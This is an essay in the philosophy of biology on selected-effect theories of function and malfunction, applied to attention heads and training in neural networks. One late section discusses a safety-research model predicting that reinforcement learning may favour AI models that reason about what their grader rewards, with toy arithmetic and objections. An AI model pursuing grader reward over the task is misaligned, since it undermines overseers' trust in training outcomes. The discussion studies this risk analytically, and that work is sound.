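On Larry Wright's 1973 account, the forerunner of these theories, a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book, and Karen Neander, in a 1991 paper, used selection to explain why a part is there. It is there because earlier parts of its type did Z, which gave their owners an advantage over rivals. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, reject this selection theory but call it the most widely accepted historical account of biological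 function.

The case against causal-role theories began from the premise that a part has a function only if it can perform it. Selected-effect theorists do not assume this. On their view, a heart has the function of pumping because of what its ancestors did, so it can have that function even when faulty muscle or valves leave it unable to pump. On Neander's account, a part malfunctions when it cannot do what selection favoured it for.

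The weak heart also falls short of this standard. Selection favoured hearts that could pump harder when their owners ran. A heart that pumps three litres a minute at rest and can pump little more when its owner climbs stairs does not do what those hearts did, even if it keeps its owner alive while sitting. Selection history seldom gives an exact figure for how much a heart must pump, but the standard no longer depends on what a doctor or a physiologist wants to explain.

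Which functions a part has depends on how far back the theorist looks. The ancestors of ostriches flew and the ancestors of blind cavefish saw, so if any past selection were enough, ostrich wings and cavefish eyes would be malfunctioning. Several theorists therefore count only recent selection. Paul Griffiths, for example, looks at the most recent period long enough for a useless part to have begun to dwindle. On this view, flying is no longer a function of an ostrich's wing, but it is still a function of a canary's broken wing. A causal-role theorist could not draw this distinction from the wing's present contribution alone.

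García-Valdecasas and Deacon also object that if functions depend on selection, William Harvey seems to have been right by luck when he worked out, two centuries before Darwin, that the heart pumps blood. The objection weighs more against Neander, who presented her theory as an analysis of what biologists mean, than against Millikan, who offered a theoretical definition. Garson compares such a definition to "water is H2O". People could recognise water before they knew its chemistry, and Harvey could likewise have recognised a function without knowing what made it one.

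Krohs and Zimmer (2023) point out in *Do ecosystems have functions?* that, on this theory, physiologists who have never studied a trait's evolution can make only tentative claims about its function. Researchers who study trained networks are better placed because they can examine checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon also object that the theory makes benefit to the organism irrelevant. This is true of present benefit, since a part that does what selection favoured is working even if the effect now harms its owner. The theory also gives no function to a part that has not yet been selected. According to The Brains Blog's *Selection is Inescapable*, Dong and Piccinini object that new mutations and new artefacts can plainly have functions.

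### Normal conditions

A sound part can fail to perform its function because it is in the wrong surroundings, as a drowning swimmer's lungs are. Millikan handles such cases with what she calls Normal conditions, which are the conditions that explain how a part's ancestors managed to perform its function. For lungs, they include air. She capitalizes "Normal" to distinguish it from "usual", and Normal conditions may be rare. Almost no sperm cell reaches an egg, but sperm cells exist now because a few did, so the Normal conditions for a sperm's tail include an egg within reach. When a tail fails to bring its cell to an egg, the tail is usually sound and the surroundings are wrong.

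Conditions also affect how much a part should do. A heart should beat faster during a run than during sleep, and a stomach doesn't need to secrete much acid when empty. Garson and Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, build this into the definition of function. Roughly, an appropriate situation is a typical one in which the trait contributes to survival or reproduction, and an appropriate rate is one that makes an adequate contribution in that situation. In *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance*, a 2011 post on The Brains Blog, Piccinini wrote that, as far as he knew, no earlier theory could account for this.

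Their paper develops Christopher Boorse's theory, which sets its standard by what is typical now, so a selected-effect theorist cannot simply adopt it. She can accept that functions are tied to particular situations and rates, but she must find those situations and rates in the history of selection. If most people spent their lives in chairs, climbing stairs might stop being a typical situation for a human heart, but it would still be one of the situations in which ancestral hearts were selected.

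In a network, a component's Normal conditions would be the inputs on which it had the effect that led training to keep it. These might be a small share of the training text. A head that copies names, for example, may have helped on one sentence in a thousand and done nothing notable on the rest.

### Davies's dilemma

Paul Davies argues that selected-effect theories cannot allow for malfunction either. Sullivan-Bissett sets out the argument in order to answer it. Davies takes the theorist to be committed to five conditions. For a trait T to have the function of doing F:

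1. past instances of T did F;
2. T was heritable;
3. doing F helped the organisms that had T to cope with their environment better than those without it;
4. as a result, they reproduced more;
5. as a result, T persisted or spread, which is why there are instances of T today.

Davies then asks what "T" refers to. Dark wings spread among peppered moths because they hid the moths from birds on sooty trees. "T" could mean wing colouring in general, including pale wings, or only the successful variant, dark wings. Davies calls these the generic trait type and the selected functional type.

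Conditions 1 to 4 seem to require "T" to mean the successful variant, because only dark wings provided camouflage. If it does, it must mean the same in condition 5 for consistency. A wing today is then an instance of T only if it has the property that made earlier ones successful. By the same reasoning, a heart that cannot pump is not an instance of the type that has the function of pumping, because it lacks the property that made ancestral hearts successful. It therefore does not have that function and cannot fail at it.

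If "T" instead means the generic type throughout, the theory assigns functions to things that do not have them. The type then includes defective instances, but it also includes every variant that lost out in selection. Pale wings would have the function of hiding moths on sooty bark, and every pale moth would have malfunctioning wings.

If Davies is right, broken parts have no function under a historical theory, just as they have none under Cummins's. Davies accepts this result, but it is a serious problem for Millikan and Neander, because explaining malfunction was one of their main reasons for defining function by history.

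### Sullivan-Bissett's reply

Sullivan-Bissett first narrows the problem by arguing that the five conditions, which explain how instances of T came to exist, show at most that an instance must start out with the successful property. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed did start out with it, so it joined the type, and nothing in the conditions implies that it left when its muscle died. Davies says that an incapacitated token is no longer a member, but Sullivan-Bissett replies that Davies gives no argument for this extra claim.

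She considers the objection that she merely assumes a looser rule for membership than Davies would accept. She answers that avoiding a switch of meaning requires only that "T" pick out tokens that had the property, which a theorist can consistently say whether or not the tokens keep it. This reply shows that Davies has not proved his conclusion, but it leaves out defects present from the start, such as a malformed heart. She admits that a theory covering only later damage would achieve little.

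For these cases she proposes two conditions. A token has the function of F-ing if and only if:

- (a) it has one of a certain set of structural properties;
- (b) it is causally descended from at least one earlier token that had a structural property from the same set, had a property that enabled it to F, and was selected for F-ing.

Condition (b) sets the standard, and condition (a) determines which things it applies to. The set in (a) must include defective hearts but exclude lungs. Sullivan-Bissett suggests one way to define it for organs, by the range of gene activity that counts as a reasonable attempt to produce something like the ancestral hearts. Gene activity within this range produces both working and defective hearts. Activity outside it produces what Millikan called "a glob of misplaced organic matter", which has no function and so cannot malfunction.

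Each condition excludes something the other allows. Lungs are causally connected to ancestral hearts, because the same ancestors had both, but lungs lack the right structure. If a molecule-for-molecule replica of a heart formed by chance, it would have the right structure but no causal connection to ancestral hearts.

Her example of a defective heart comes from Holt-Oram syndrome, a rare inherited condition that deforms the arms and heart. Mutations in a single gene, TBX5, cause it. Most of them stop the body from making a protein that switches on other genes needed for normal development. The most common heart defect is a hole in the wall between the left and right sides. The heart meets condition (a) because development otherwise produced something close to an ordinary heart. It meets (b) because it descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping. It therefore has the function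 of pumping, even though it pumps badly.

This answers the dilemma by using two types, one for the tokens whose success explains the trait and a wider one for the tokens that resulted. "T" changes its meaning between conditions 4 and 5, but explicitly and for a reason. Bodies still build hearts because working hearts succeeded, and the same process sometimes builds a bad one.

But the Holt-Oram heart is an easy case because it still pumps. Sullivan-Bissett imagines a harder one, a heart that radiation poisoning has prevented from ever pumping without artificial help. She counts it as malfunctioning if the gene activity that produced it stayed within the range. On her reading, Millikan would instead call it a heart produced under abnormal conditions, because Millikan requires a part to have come about in roughly the historically Normal way. Sullivan-Bissett thinks this requirement would make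 malfunction very rare.

The range therefore matters a great deal. She says that it depends on which physical features selection acts on, that it cannot be known in advance, and that some vagueness is unavoidable. That seems reasonable for hearts, because embryologists know a good deal about how hearts usually develop. Nobody has worked out a similar range for the parts of neural networks.

### Types and tokens in a network

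To apply any of this to a network, we have to decide which things are the tokens, meaning instances of a type, not the pieces of text that language models process. Suppose an attention head has the function of copying names. There are at least three ways to say what the other tokens of its type are.

A head's ancestors might be the same head at earlier checkpoints. Head 7 of layer 10 after 100,000 updates came from head 7 of layer 10 after 50,000 updates through a long series of small changes, so descent is easy to establish. But "head 7 of layer 10" names only a position, and the head there may do something quite different at the later checkpoint, just as pale and dark are both wing colours. If a shared position were enough for a shared function, the result would be the over-generous half of Davies's dilemma. The type must therefore also depend on something about the head's weights or behaviour.

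The tokens might instead be the head's activations on different inputs. This fits how researchers talk when they say that a head failed on one prompt and succeeded on another. But an activation is something the head does, as a heartbeat is something a heart does. In a frozen network, one activation does not descend from another, since the same weights produce both. A single bad performance also shows little about the part. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) point out in *On malfunctioning software* that a sound anti-aircraft missile may miss its target, and that a missile is faulty only if it cannot hit a suitable target.

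The tokens might instead be copies of the finished model. A company may run thousands of copies on different machines, each with its own copy of the head. These are copies in the literal sense, and the released weights are their common ancestor. Comparing them can expose damage to one copy, but not a fault that training left in them all.

Copies are the right tokens for asking whether something went wrong after training, and checkpoints for asking whether something went wrong during training. Activations provide the evidence in both cases, because researchers can only tell what a head can do by running it.

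### Damage after training and defects formed in training

If training can give functions to the parts of neural networks, Sullivan-Bissett's distinction between later damage and inborn defects also applies to them, although some cases do not belong to the category one would expect.

Hardware faults are the simplest case. A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and a memory fault can flip one. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the first bit of 0.5 turns it into −0.5, and flipping the second turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A head may work when the machine loads it and stop working a moment later because of such a flip. Like the heart that fails in old age, the head once had the capacity it now lacks, so it can count as malfunctioning even under the unamended selected-effect theory.

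Pruning is usually similar. To make a model smaller and faster, developers remove weights or whole components that seem to matter little. A head that can no longer copy names because it lost some of its weights is damaged, even though the removal was deliberate. If developers remove the whole head, no part is left to malfunction. Later heads that relied on its signal may then give bad results and still be sound, because they lack a Normal condition for their work, like a healthy heart with no blood to pump.

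A head that fails in a low-precision copy of a model is more like a malformed heart than a heart damaged later. To save memory, developers convert a model's weights to a format with fewer possible values. In a format that allowed only steps of 0.1, which is coarser than real formats, weights of 0.137 and 0.112 would both become 0.1. Conversion writes a new set of weights and leaves the original untouched, so if rounding stops a head from telling two names apart, the copied head never had that ability, although the original head did. The copied head can malfunction only if a token that was defective from the start can belong to the type, so Sullivan-Bissett's two conditions are needed here. The head descends from one that worked, and each of its weights is close to the original, so it plausibly falls within the permitted range. A conversion program that wrote the weights in the wrong order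 would produce something more like the glob.

Closeness is only a rough guide to the range, since a single flipped bit can ruin a head while slight rounding of every weight may hardly affect it. A better test might be based on how the weights came about, as Sullivan-Bissett's is based on gene activity. But hearts and lungs develop through different patterns of gene activity, whereas one training procedure produces every head in a network, including heads that do unrelated things or nothing at all. Condition (a) therefore does less to separate types of network components, and they have to be distinguished mostly by descent.

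Defects that form during training are harder to classify. Suppose that a head copied names well at one checkpoint and badly at a later one. If training still favoured name-copying when an unlucky update spoiled the head, then the head lost a capacity, and the case resembles damage after training. If training had stopped favouring name-copying in that head, perhaps because another head did it better, then copying names is no longer the head's function, just as flight is no longer the function of an ostrich's wing, and copying them badly is not a malfunction. Comparing the two checkpoints is not enough to distinguish these cases. Researchers would also need to know whether name-copying by that head was still lowering the loss in the period before the decline.

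Now suppose that the head never copied names, although the developers wanted it to. An animal with a malformed heart has ancestors whose hearts pumped. A network trained from random weights has no ancestors, so if no earlier version of this head copied names, condition (b) is not met. Copying names is then not the head's function, and the head is not malfunctioning. The developers may be right to call the training run a failure, but there is no standard in the head's history that it falls short of.

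Comparing training runs could recover a standard for malfunction. Krohs and Zimmer describe an approach on which a plan, or something like one, fixes a type, and a token malfunctions if it deviates too far from the type to do what other tokens of that type do. Some basket-makers work without a plan, and the sequence of steps they follow fixes the type instead. A training recipe is also a sequence of steps, so if nine runs out of ten produced a head that copied names, the tenth network could count as a defective product of the recipe. But the runs start from different random weights, so the head that copies names may sit in a different position in each network, and it would be unclear which head in the tenth was defective. The standard would also come from what the recipe usually produces, not from what selection favoured.

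Two idle attention heads can have the same causal role but different selection histories. Training kept one head because of something it did, and corrupted weights later disabled it. The other head was never useful. Only the first is broken, because it no longer does what training kept it for.

### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi and colleagues argue that software cannot fail in the way that hearts and screwdrivers can. If they are right, and trained weights are software, it may be a mistake to say that a network's components malfunction.

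They distinguish two ways for an artefact to go wrong, only the first of which involves failing at its function. An artefact dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor that has missing teeth and sometimes fails to start the car. An artefact misfunctions if it performs its function but has a bad and avoidable side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but burns the photographer's hands.

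The argument against software dysfunction compares copies:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it performs worse than its type gives reason to expect.
2. A program's code fixes what its copies do, and all copies have the same code.
3. So, hardware faults aside, no copy performs worse than the others.
4. If every copy does the wrong thing, the error lies in the design.

Suppose a programmer tries to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them. Floridi and colleagues say each copy should be judged as an adding program, and as an adding program it works perfectly. Their real example is a 2008 update to the online game EVE Online, which contained a file with the same name as one that Windows needed to start up. Thousands of computers then failed to start. Every copy of the update had this effect, so the fault lay with its designers. Floridi and colleagues conclude that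 Millikan was wrong to think that every functional category can have defective members.

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply that the argument relies on two false assumptions. The first is that engineers completely control what a machine does through the software, when software has become too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault. The second is that a piece of software is a self-contained unit. Creating and running it involves many other activities, so its performance can get worse without a hardware failure or a design error.

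For faithful copies of a trained model, the argument holds up fairly well, since any fault from training is the same in all of them. But step 4 requires tracing the fault to a design, and nobody designed the head. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) reports Hurshman's argument that components of opaque networks have no functions derived from engineers' intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. The paper rejects this conclusion. Developers do design the training program and choose the data, so one can still hold them responsible for the bad head, but their responsibility doesn't establish whether the head fails at anything.

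The adding program example implies that if the standard for a head is whatever its weights compute, no head can ever fall short. Causal-role theorists face the same difficulty. A selected-effect theorist can instead judge the head by what earlier versions of it did. Floridi and colleagues' definition of dysfunction does not rule this out, since it requires only a type and a justified expectation. They allow other ways of dividing software into types and tokens, and they say that a camera model that never takes pictures might be dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. It seems that a checkpoint could likewise be dysfunctional compared with the line of checkpoints it belongs to.

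Damaged copies make step 3 harder to defend. Floridi and colleagues ask whether software malfunctions when a scratch on a disc corrupts one of its instructions, and they call it debatable whether a failed memory register counts as a software malfunction. They suggest that if the hardware is always to blame, there is very little sense in which software can malfunction. But suppose that a memory fault changes one weight while a machine is saving a model, and somebody then copies the file to a new machine with no faults. The head that used to copy names fails there too, and on every machine that receives the file. The hardware that caused the damage may have been thrown away by then, and undamaged copies of the model still work.

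Floridi and colleagues could answer that the altered file has different weights, so it is a different piece of software rather than a copy of the model, and it computes its own function perfectly. Davies similarly says that a heart without the successful property no longer belongs to the type. Sullivan-Bissett's reply to Davies also applies here. The file descends from the released weights and differs from them in one number out of billions, and engineers would repair it by restoring that number. If these facts make it a damaged copy of the model, then its head still has the function of copying names and fails at it.

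## Does training give components functions?

An attention head can malfunction, in the selected-effect sense, only if training can give it a function. Natural selection kept hearts because hearts that pumped helped their owners leave descendants. A training program adjusts a head's weights many thousands of times until the head copies names, but the head never dies or reproduces, and there is usually only one network. Whether training counts as selection depends on what selection requires.

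### Lasting instead of reproducing

Garson argues that selection doesn't require reproduction. On his generalised theory, a part's function is whatever it did that led to its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population, meaning that it left more copies or lasted longer than other members. Selected-effect theorists accept natural selection as a source of functions because it explains why a part exists, separates functions from accidents and allows for malfunction. Garson argues that differential retention does the same, so theorists who exclude it need a reason, and he thinks nobody has given a convincing one.

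His main example is the synapse, the junction through which one neuron affects another. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for several months. In a normal cat, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In these kittens, most cells came to respond only to the open eye, and uncovering the other eye did not reverse the change. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept roughly normal responses, so disuse alone does not explain the change. Instead, the active synapses had driven out the idle ones.

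Synapses do not reproduce, but here the survival of some caused the loss of others. According to Garson, whatever a synapse did that caused it to survive becomes its new function. In the kitten, that was carrying visual information to the rest of the brain.

Justine Kingsbury challenged theories of this kind with the example of large rocks on a beach. The harder rocks last longer because they are harder, yet hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson replies that the rocks are not a population, because members of a population affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, whereas how fast each rock wears away does not depend on the others.

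Karen Neander then suggested piling the rocks up, so that the hard ones grind down the soft ones. To deal with this, Garson borrows a measure called linkage from the philosopher John Matthewson:

linkage = pairs that affect each other's survival ÷ all possible pairs

In a pyramid of ten rocks, each rock presses only on its neighbours, so 18 of the 45 possible pairs interact, a linkage of 0.4. In a newborn rat, several neurons connect to each muscle fibre and only one connection survives. Each connection can succeed only if all the others fail, so linkage is almost perfect. Garson considers requiring a linkage well above 0.5, but admits that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Alternatively, functions could come in degrees, and the rocks would have a very low degree of function at best.

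The result depends heavily on which group one measures. A referee pointed out that the neurons in one region of the hippocampus have a linkage of about 0.08, well below that of the rock pile. Garson agrees, and says the relevant population is only the synapses competing for the same target. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, thinks that marking out such a population is the hardest part of showing that selection has occurred.

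### Why strengthening is not enough

Some synapses strengthen without competing with others. Under Hebb's rule, a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, imagines four neurons, A, B, C and D. A and C often fire together, so their connection strengthens, while B and D fire out of step, so theirs weakens. If neither connection affects the other, there has been no selection. Garson calls this neural construction and holds that it can at most amplify functions that already exist.

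The restriction is meant to avoid a problem with Larry Wright's early theory, which counted any effect that explains why a thing persists as its function. Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas and knocks out every scientist who comes to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but that is not its function. Almost all synapses that grow through use reinforce themselves in a similar way. If such self-reinforcement were enough for a function, Garson says, nearly everything that groups of neurons do together would be a function, including producing epileptic seizures.

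### Gradient descent and the question of rivals

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training is close enough to natural selection to confer functions. In their view, the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the loss, and configurations that reduce prediction error tend to persist, just as traits that improve fitness do. They accept one crucial difference, which is that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They think this is irrelevant to whether training confers functions, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

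Garson's theory does not require random variation either, since he allows that selection could act on synapses that neural activity had produced. It does require rivals, which are harder to find in training. A training run holds only one configuration at a time, and each step overwrites the last. The neighbouring configurations that would have raised the loss never existed, so they were not competitors. Developers do select among rivals when they train several networks and release the best one, and a head may have helped its network win. But a choice between a few whole networks explains little about any particular head.

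Considered one weight at a time, gradient descent looks more like construction, because it builds up whatever the network needs. But the objection about seizures is weaker against gradient descent than against Hebb's rule. Hebb's rule strengthens a connection because two neurons were active together, whatever the result, while a gradient depends on how the weight affects the loss. Wiring that filled a network's output with nonsense would raise the loss, so training would tend to weaken it.

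Real competition arises when two circuits can reduce the same error. Suppose the correct output is 10 and the network adds the contributions of circuits A and B. Each circuit multiplies an incoming signal, 3 in A and 1 in B, by two weights in turn. Suppose also that the developers use weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. Both circuits start with small positive weights, and the loss pushes those weights up with a strength proportional to the remaining error multiplied by the circuit's signal. The weights stop growing when the error is small enough that decay balances this push. Because A's signal is three times as strong, this happens in A at a third of the error at which it happens in B. If B's weights stop growing at an error of 0.3, A's keep growing until the error falls to 0.1.

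So A keeps growing until the error is down to 0.1. The push on B is then too weak to offset the decay, and B shrinks towards zero. Without A, B would have grown until the output was 9.7 and then stayed there. B disappears because A reduces the error, just as the synapses from the covered eye disappeared because the other eye was open. The limited resource here is the remaining error. Neuroscientists have proposed that the kittens' synapses similarly compete for a chemical the target neuron makes. On Garson's theory, A would acquire the function of supplying that part of the output. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a larger case, a network that first memorised sums and lost the memorising components after it had learned a general method.

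Without weight decay, B would keep whatever weights it had when the error reached zero, because a zero gradient doesn't change the weights. A part can therefore survive training without being useful. Weight decay makes survival better evidence of usefulness, but not proof, since training may end before a small decay removes a useless part.

It is less clear how far these contests extend. Every weight's gradient depends on the error in the final output, and nearly every other weight affects that error. A simple count of pairs would therefore give a whole network a linkage close to 1. But a head that acts only on French text hardly changes the error on computer code. If only substantial effects count, the populations are groups of components that act on the same predictions. Even these groups are less distinct than synapses, because circuits share weights and single units often do several jobs.

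Components also help each other, as in the indirect-object circuit, where the name movers rely on signals from earlier heads. Garson allows items to count as a population because they help each other survive, as long as some of them then last better than others. This makes it easier for the parts of a network to count as a population, but it also makes his theory more vulnerable to Francis Crick's complaint that almost anybody's account of how synapses form could be called a theory of selection.

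### Trial and error in reinforcement learning

Kingsbury also doubts that learning is generally a form of selection. According to Garson, she criticises selected-effect theorists for relying on trial and error, since an animal can learn by imitating another without trying alternatives. Garson replies that he claims only that trial and error creates functions where it occurs.

Next-word prediction resembles imitation. Training raises the probability of the word that came next in the text, whether or not the network would have produced it. The network does not have to output the word first and succeed with it.

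Reinforcement learning is much closer to trial and error. When the model that sampled eight answers to a sum got two right, each correct answer got a multiplier of 0.75. If seven are correct, the average reward is 0.875 and the multiplier falls to 0.125. If all eight are correct, the multiplier is zero and nothing changes. So how strongly training reinforces an answer depends on the rewards of the other answers. The answers' probabilities must also add up to one, so if one answer becomes more likely, others must become less likely. Some models of the brain produce competition in the same way, by keeping the total strength of a neuron's inputs constant. All 28 pairs among the eight answers affect each other, which gives a linkage of 1.

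Even here, training selects a disposition to give certain answers, which is not the same as selecting an attention head. Garson makes the same distinction about drug addiction. Drugs reinforce drug-taking over other behaviour, so on his theory drug-taking acquires a function, which includes releasing dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. This would hold even if every change in the synapses were merely Hebbian. Whether the synapses acquire functions too depends on whether strengthening some of them weakens others, and he says nobody yet knows for certain whether it does.

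Reinforcement learning therefore gives functions to a model's behaviour more clearly than to its parts. To infer a particular head's function from the behaviour's function, a theorist must either show that components compete with one another or use an account of function that does not require competition.

### Functions without rivals

Millikan's theory distinguishes direct functions, which come from a thing's own selection history, from derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. Roloff explains derived functions with Millikan's example of a chameleon, assuming for illustration that it changes colour for camouflage. The mechanism in its skin has the relational function of producing a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. On an unusual leaf, the mechanism may produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern has no selection history, but it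 still has the derived function of hiding the chameleon from predators.

More exactly, an item has a derived function F2 if three conditions hold:

1. its producer has two functions, F1 and F2;
2. the producer achieves F2 by first achieving F1;
3. the producer made the item in roughly the way that it historically achieved F1.

In the chameleon, F1 is producing a matching colour and F2 is avoiding predators.

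A training program could be a producer in this sense. Its relational function would be to produce weights suited to whatever data it receives, with the further effect of predicting those data. The program needs a function before it can pass one on. It may get one from its designers, or from the fact that developers went on reusing training methods that worked. The heads it produces would then have a derived function, even if they never competed with other heads.

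A part that never worked can also have a derived function. The third condition requires only a rough match with the historical process, because Millikan wants malformed products to keep their functions. A head that contributed nothing throughout training could therefore still be failing to perform a function. But that function would be helping to predict the data, which every head shares. Calling a head a failed name-copier requires a more specific function.

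Circumstances sometimes determine a specific function. A bee returning from a patch of flowers performs a dance that directs other bees to the flowers. If the nectar lies to the southeast, the dance has the derived function of making them fly southeast. In a language model, the training data determine which predictions the whole network should make, but they do not determine which head should copy names. To find the specific function of a head that copies names, one still has to look at what it was doing when training strengthened it.

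Garson thinks derived functions are an unnecessary complication. Millikan needs them because her theory otherwise excludes things that do not reproduce. Garson also finds it hard to say which producer is relevant. The part of a reader's brain that recognises written words, for example, could derive its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating or for tracking correlations. Roloff replies that derived functions only redescribe relational functions, which any selected-effect theory, including Garson's, must accept. Identifying the producer is less difficult in networks, because it is a program that researchers can read.

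The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers another account that does not require rivals. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's account to language models. On this account, what counts as success for a system depends on which outcomes helped stabilise its dispositions in the past. Shea describes three stabilising processes: natural selection, contribution to the survival of an individual system, and learning from feedback. A frog's tendency to snap at small dark flying things became stable because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

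Gradient descent is learning from feedback, whether or not any part of the network had competitors. Hebb's rule would not count, because it strengthens a connection regardless of the outcome. According to Williams, training on next-word prediction stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations. Later training on human ratings can stabilise a disposition to give answers that people judge appropriate, for instance because they are helpful or honest. The two kinds of training therefore give the same network different standards of success.

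Shea's account fits gradient descent better than Garson's does, but Williams uses it to identify the tasks of whole models. Extending it to a head requires evidence that feedback stabilised the head's contribution. A system can do something well without this kind of history. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat and builds a radiator to explain it. The radiator gives off heat just as well, but the scientist has missed that the bulb's heat is a side effect of producing light. Similarly, a researcher can find the heads responsible for a model's performance on a grammatical task without showing that training shaped them for that task.

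### Measuring what training rewarded

Researchers can test part of this directly, because they can record every change to a network's weights. In 2019 Janice Lan and colleagues introduced a measure called loss change allocation, which divides each change in the loss among the weights:

credit for a weight = gradient for that weight × change in that weight

The gradient here is the one for the whole training set. A negative credit means that the change helped to lower the loss.

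In a network with two weights and a full gradient of (0.4, −0.1), an ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by −0.04 and +0.01. The credits are 0.4 × (−0.04) = −0.016 and −0.1 × 0.01 = −0.001, so the loss falls by about 0.017, mostly because of the change in the first weight.

In practice, the training program estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Suppose that an unrepresentative batch gives (−0.2, −0.1) instead. The first weight moves by +0.02 and the second by +0.01. The credits are +0.008 and −0.001, so the loss on the whole training set rises by about 0.007. The first weight moved in the direction that reduces the loss on the batch, but the change made the network worse.

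Lan's team applied a more precise version of this calculation to small networks that classify images. At any given step, barely more than half of the weights moved in a direction that lowered the loss. In some layers, the changes over all of training raised the loss on balance. The team suggested that those layers were lagging behind the others as the weights oscillated. Improvements also tended to happen at the same moments in different layers.

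Training therefore changes many weights in ways that do not help, and the fact that training produced a feature is weak evidence that it was ever useful. But these credits measure the effect of changing the weights, not what each part contributes. A weight that never moves gets no credit, even if the network depends on its initial value. A layer whose weight changes did more harm than good in total may still be essential to the network, which ablation would reveal.

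By adding up a head's credits, researchers could estimate whether the changes to the head were lowering the loss. They could also calculate the credits separately for sentences that require copying a name, which would help with the head that copied names well at one checkpoint and badly at a later one. If strengthening its name-copying just before the decline would still have lowered the loss, the head probably lost an ability that training still favoured. Computing an exact credit requires a gradient over all the training data at every step, so researchers would have to rely on samples for a large language model. The measure also doesn't identify rivals, so it bears more directly on Shea's question of what feedback stabilised than on Garson's question of what outlasted what.

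### Selection among an AI's motivations

Some AI safety researchers apply the idea of selection to larger patterns in a model's behaviour. Their behavioural selection model predicts that reinforcement learning will increase whatever patterns of thought lead to highly rewarded behaviour. They want to know which motivations a trained AI is likely to have, especially whether it will come to reason about how to get reward.

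The arithmetic is simple in a toy case. Suppose that a model reasons about what its grader will reward in a fraction p of its answers. These answers earn an average reward of a, and the rest earn b. The expected reward is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b

If training adjusts the log-odds of the pattern, which are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), the push towards the pattern is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

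With p at 0.01, a at 0.7 and b at 0.5, the push is about 0.002. With p at 0.5, it is 0.05, about 25 times as strong. A useful pattern therefore spreads slowly while it is rare. Meanwhile, the model may get better at the task without it. If b reaches 0.7 while the pattern is still rare, the push disappears.

On this model, more varied training could favour reasoning about reward over task-specific skills, even if that habit starts out very rare. Thinking about the grader might help a little with a hundred different kinds of task, while skill at one kind may not carry over to the others. All hundred kinds would then reinforce the general habit, but only one would reinforce each particular skill.

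This resembles Garson's theory, with answers that show the pattern competing with answers that do not. If the pattern spread because it earned reward, earning reward would be its function. But using the model to predict motivations faces several objections.

A model can earn high reward without thinking about reward. For example, it could memorise a good action for every training situation. A model that cares about helping users and one that cares about its score may also behave identically throughout training, so selection favours neither. Which one develops then depends on what the model was like before reinforcement learning, or on which pattern is easier to learn. Thinking about the grader may also take extra computation, and may be useless if the model lacks the ordinary skills to act on its conclusions.

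The toy model also assumes that answers divide into those that show a pattern and those that do not. Real answers show many patterns at once, and training reinforces them together. If the two correct answers to a sum both happen to begin with a polite phrase, the update makes the phrase more likely too. Over many batches, a useless phrase should appear in wrong answers about as often as in right ones, so its advantage should average out. But a motivation that regularly accompanies good answers without helping to produce them would keep its advantage and spread without having the function of earning reward.

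Researchers also don't know whether real training follows equations this simple. They could test the equations on a small language model by training it to show a pattern at a known rate, measuring the rewards with and without the pattern, and checking whether the pattern then spreads as fast as the equations predict.

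## By what standard is a component judged?

Even if training gives functions to the parts of a network, it may be unclear which functions they have. A part that helped to lower the loss usually did several things, and any of them could be the standard for judging it later. Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, usually using the example of a frog catching flies.

### The frog and the pellet

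A frog shoots out its tongue at almost any small dark thing that moves quickly past it. In the wild this is often a fly, which it eats, but it may also snap at an air gun pellet. A detector in its visual system sends the signal that triggers the tongue. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists three plausible candidates for what the signal indicates: a fly, food, or merely a small dark moving thing.

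This question is about what the signal represents, which is closely tied to function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which what a mental state represents depends at least partly on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. On such a theory, a signal triggered by a pellet is wrong if the detector's function is to signal food, but right if its function is to signal small dark moving things.

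The history of selection rules out some answers. Frogs may have snapped at pellets before, but doing so never helped them leave descendants, so signalling pellets is not the detector's function. The three plausible candidates all help to explain why frogs with this detector did well. Karen Neander points out that the frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food.

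Suppose a detector fires 100 times, always at a small dark moving thing, and 75 of those things are edible. It was right every time if its function is to signal small dark moving things, but only 75 times if its function is to signal food, though each correct signal then identifies a meal. As Bergman reports, Manolo Martínez describes the choice between these two functions as a trade-off between signals that are more often true and signals that are more useful when true.

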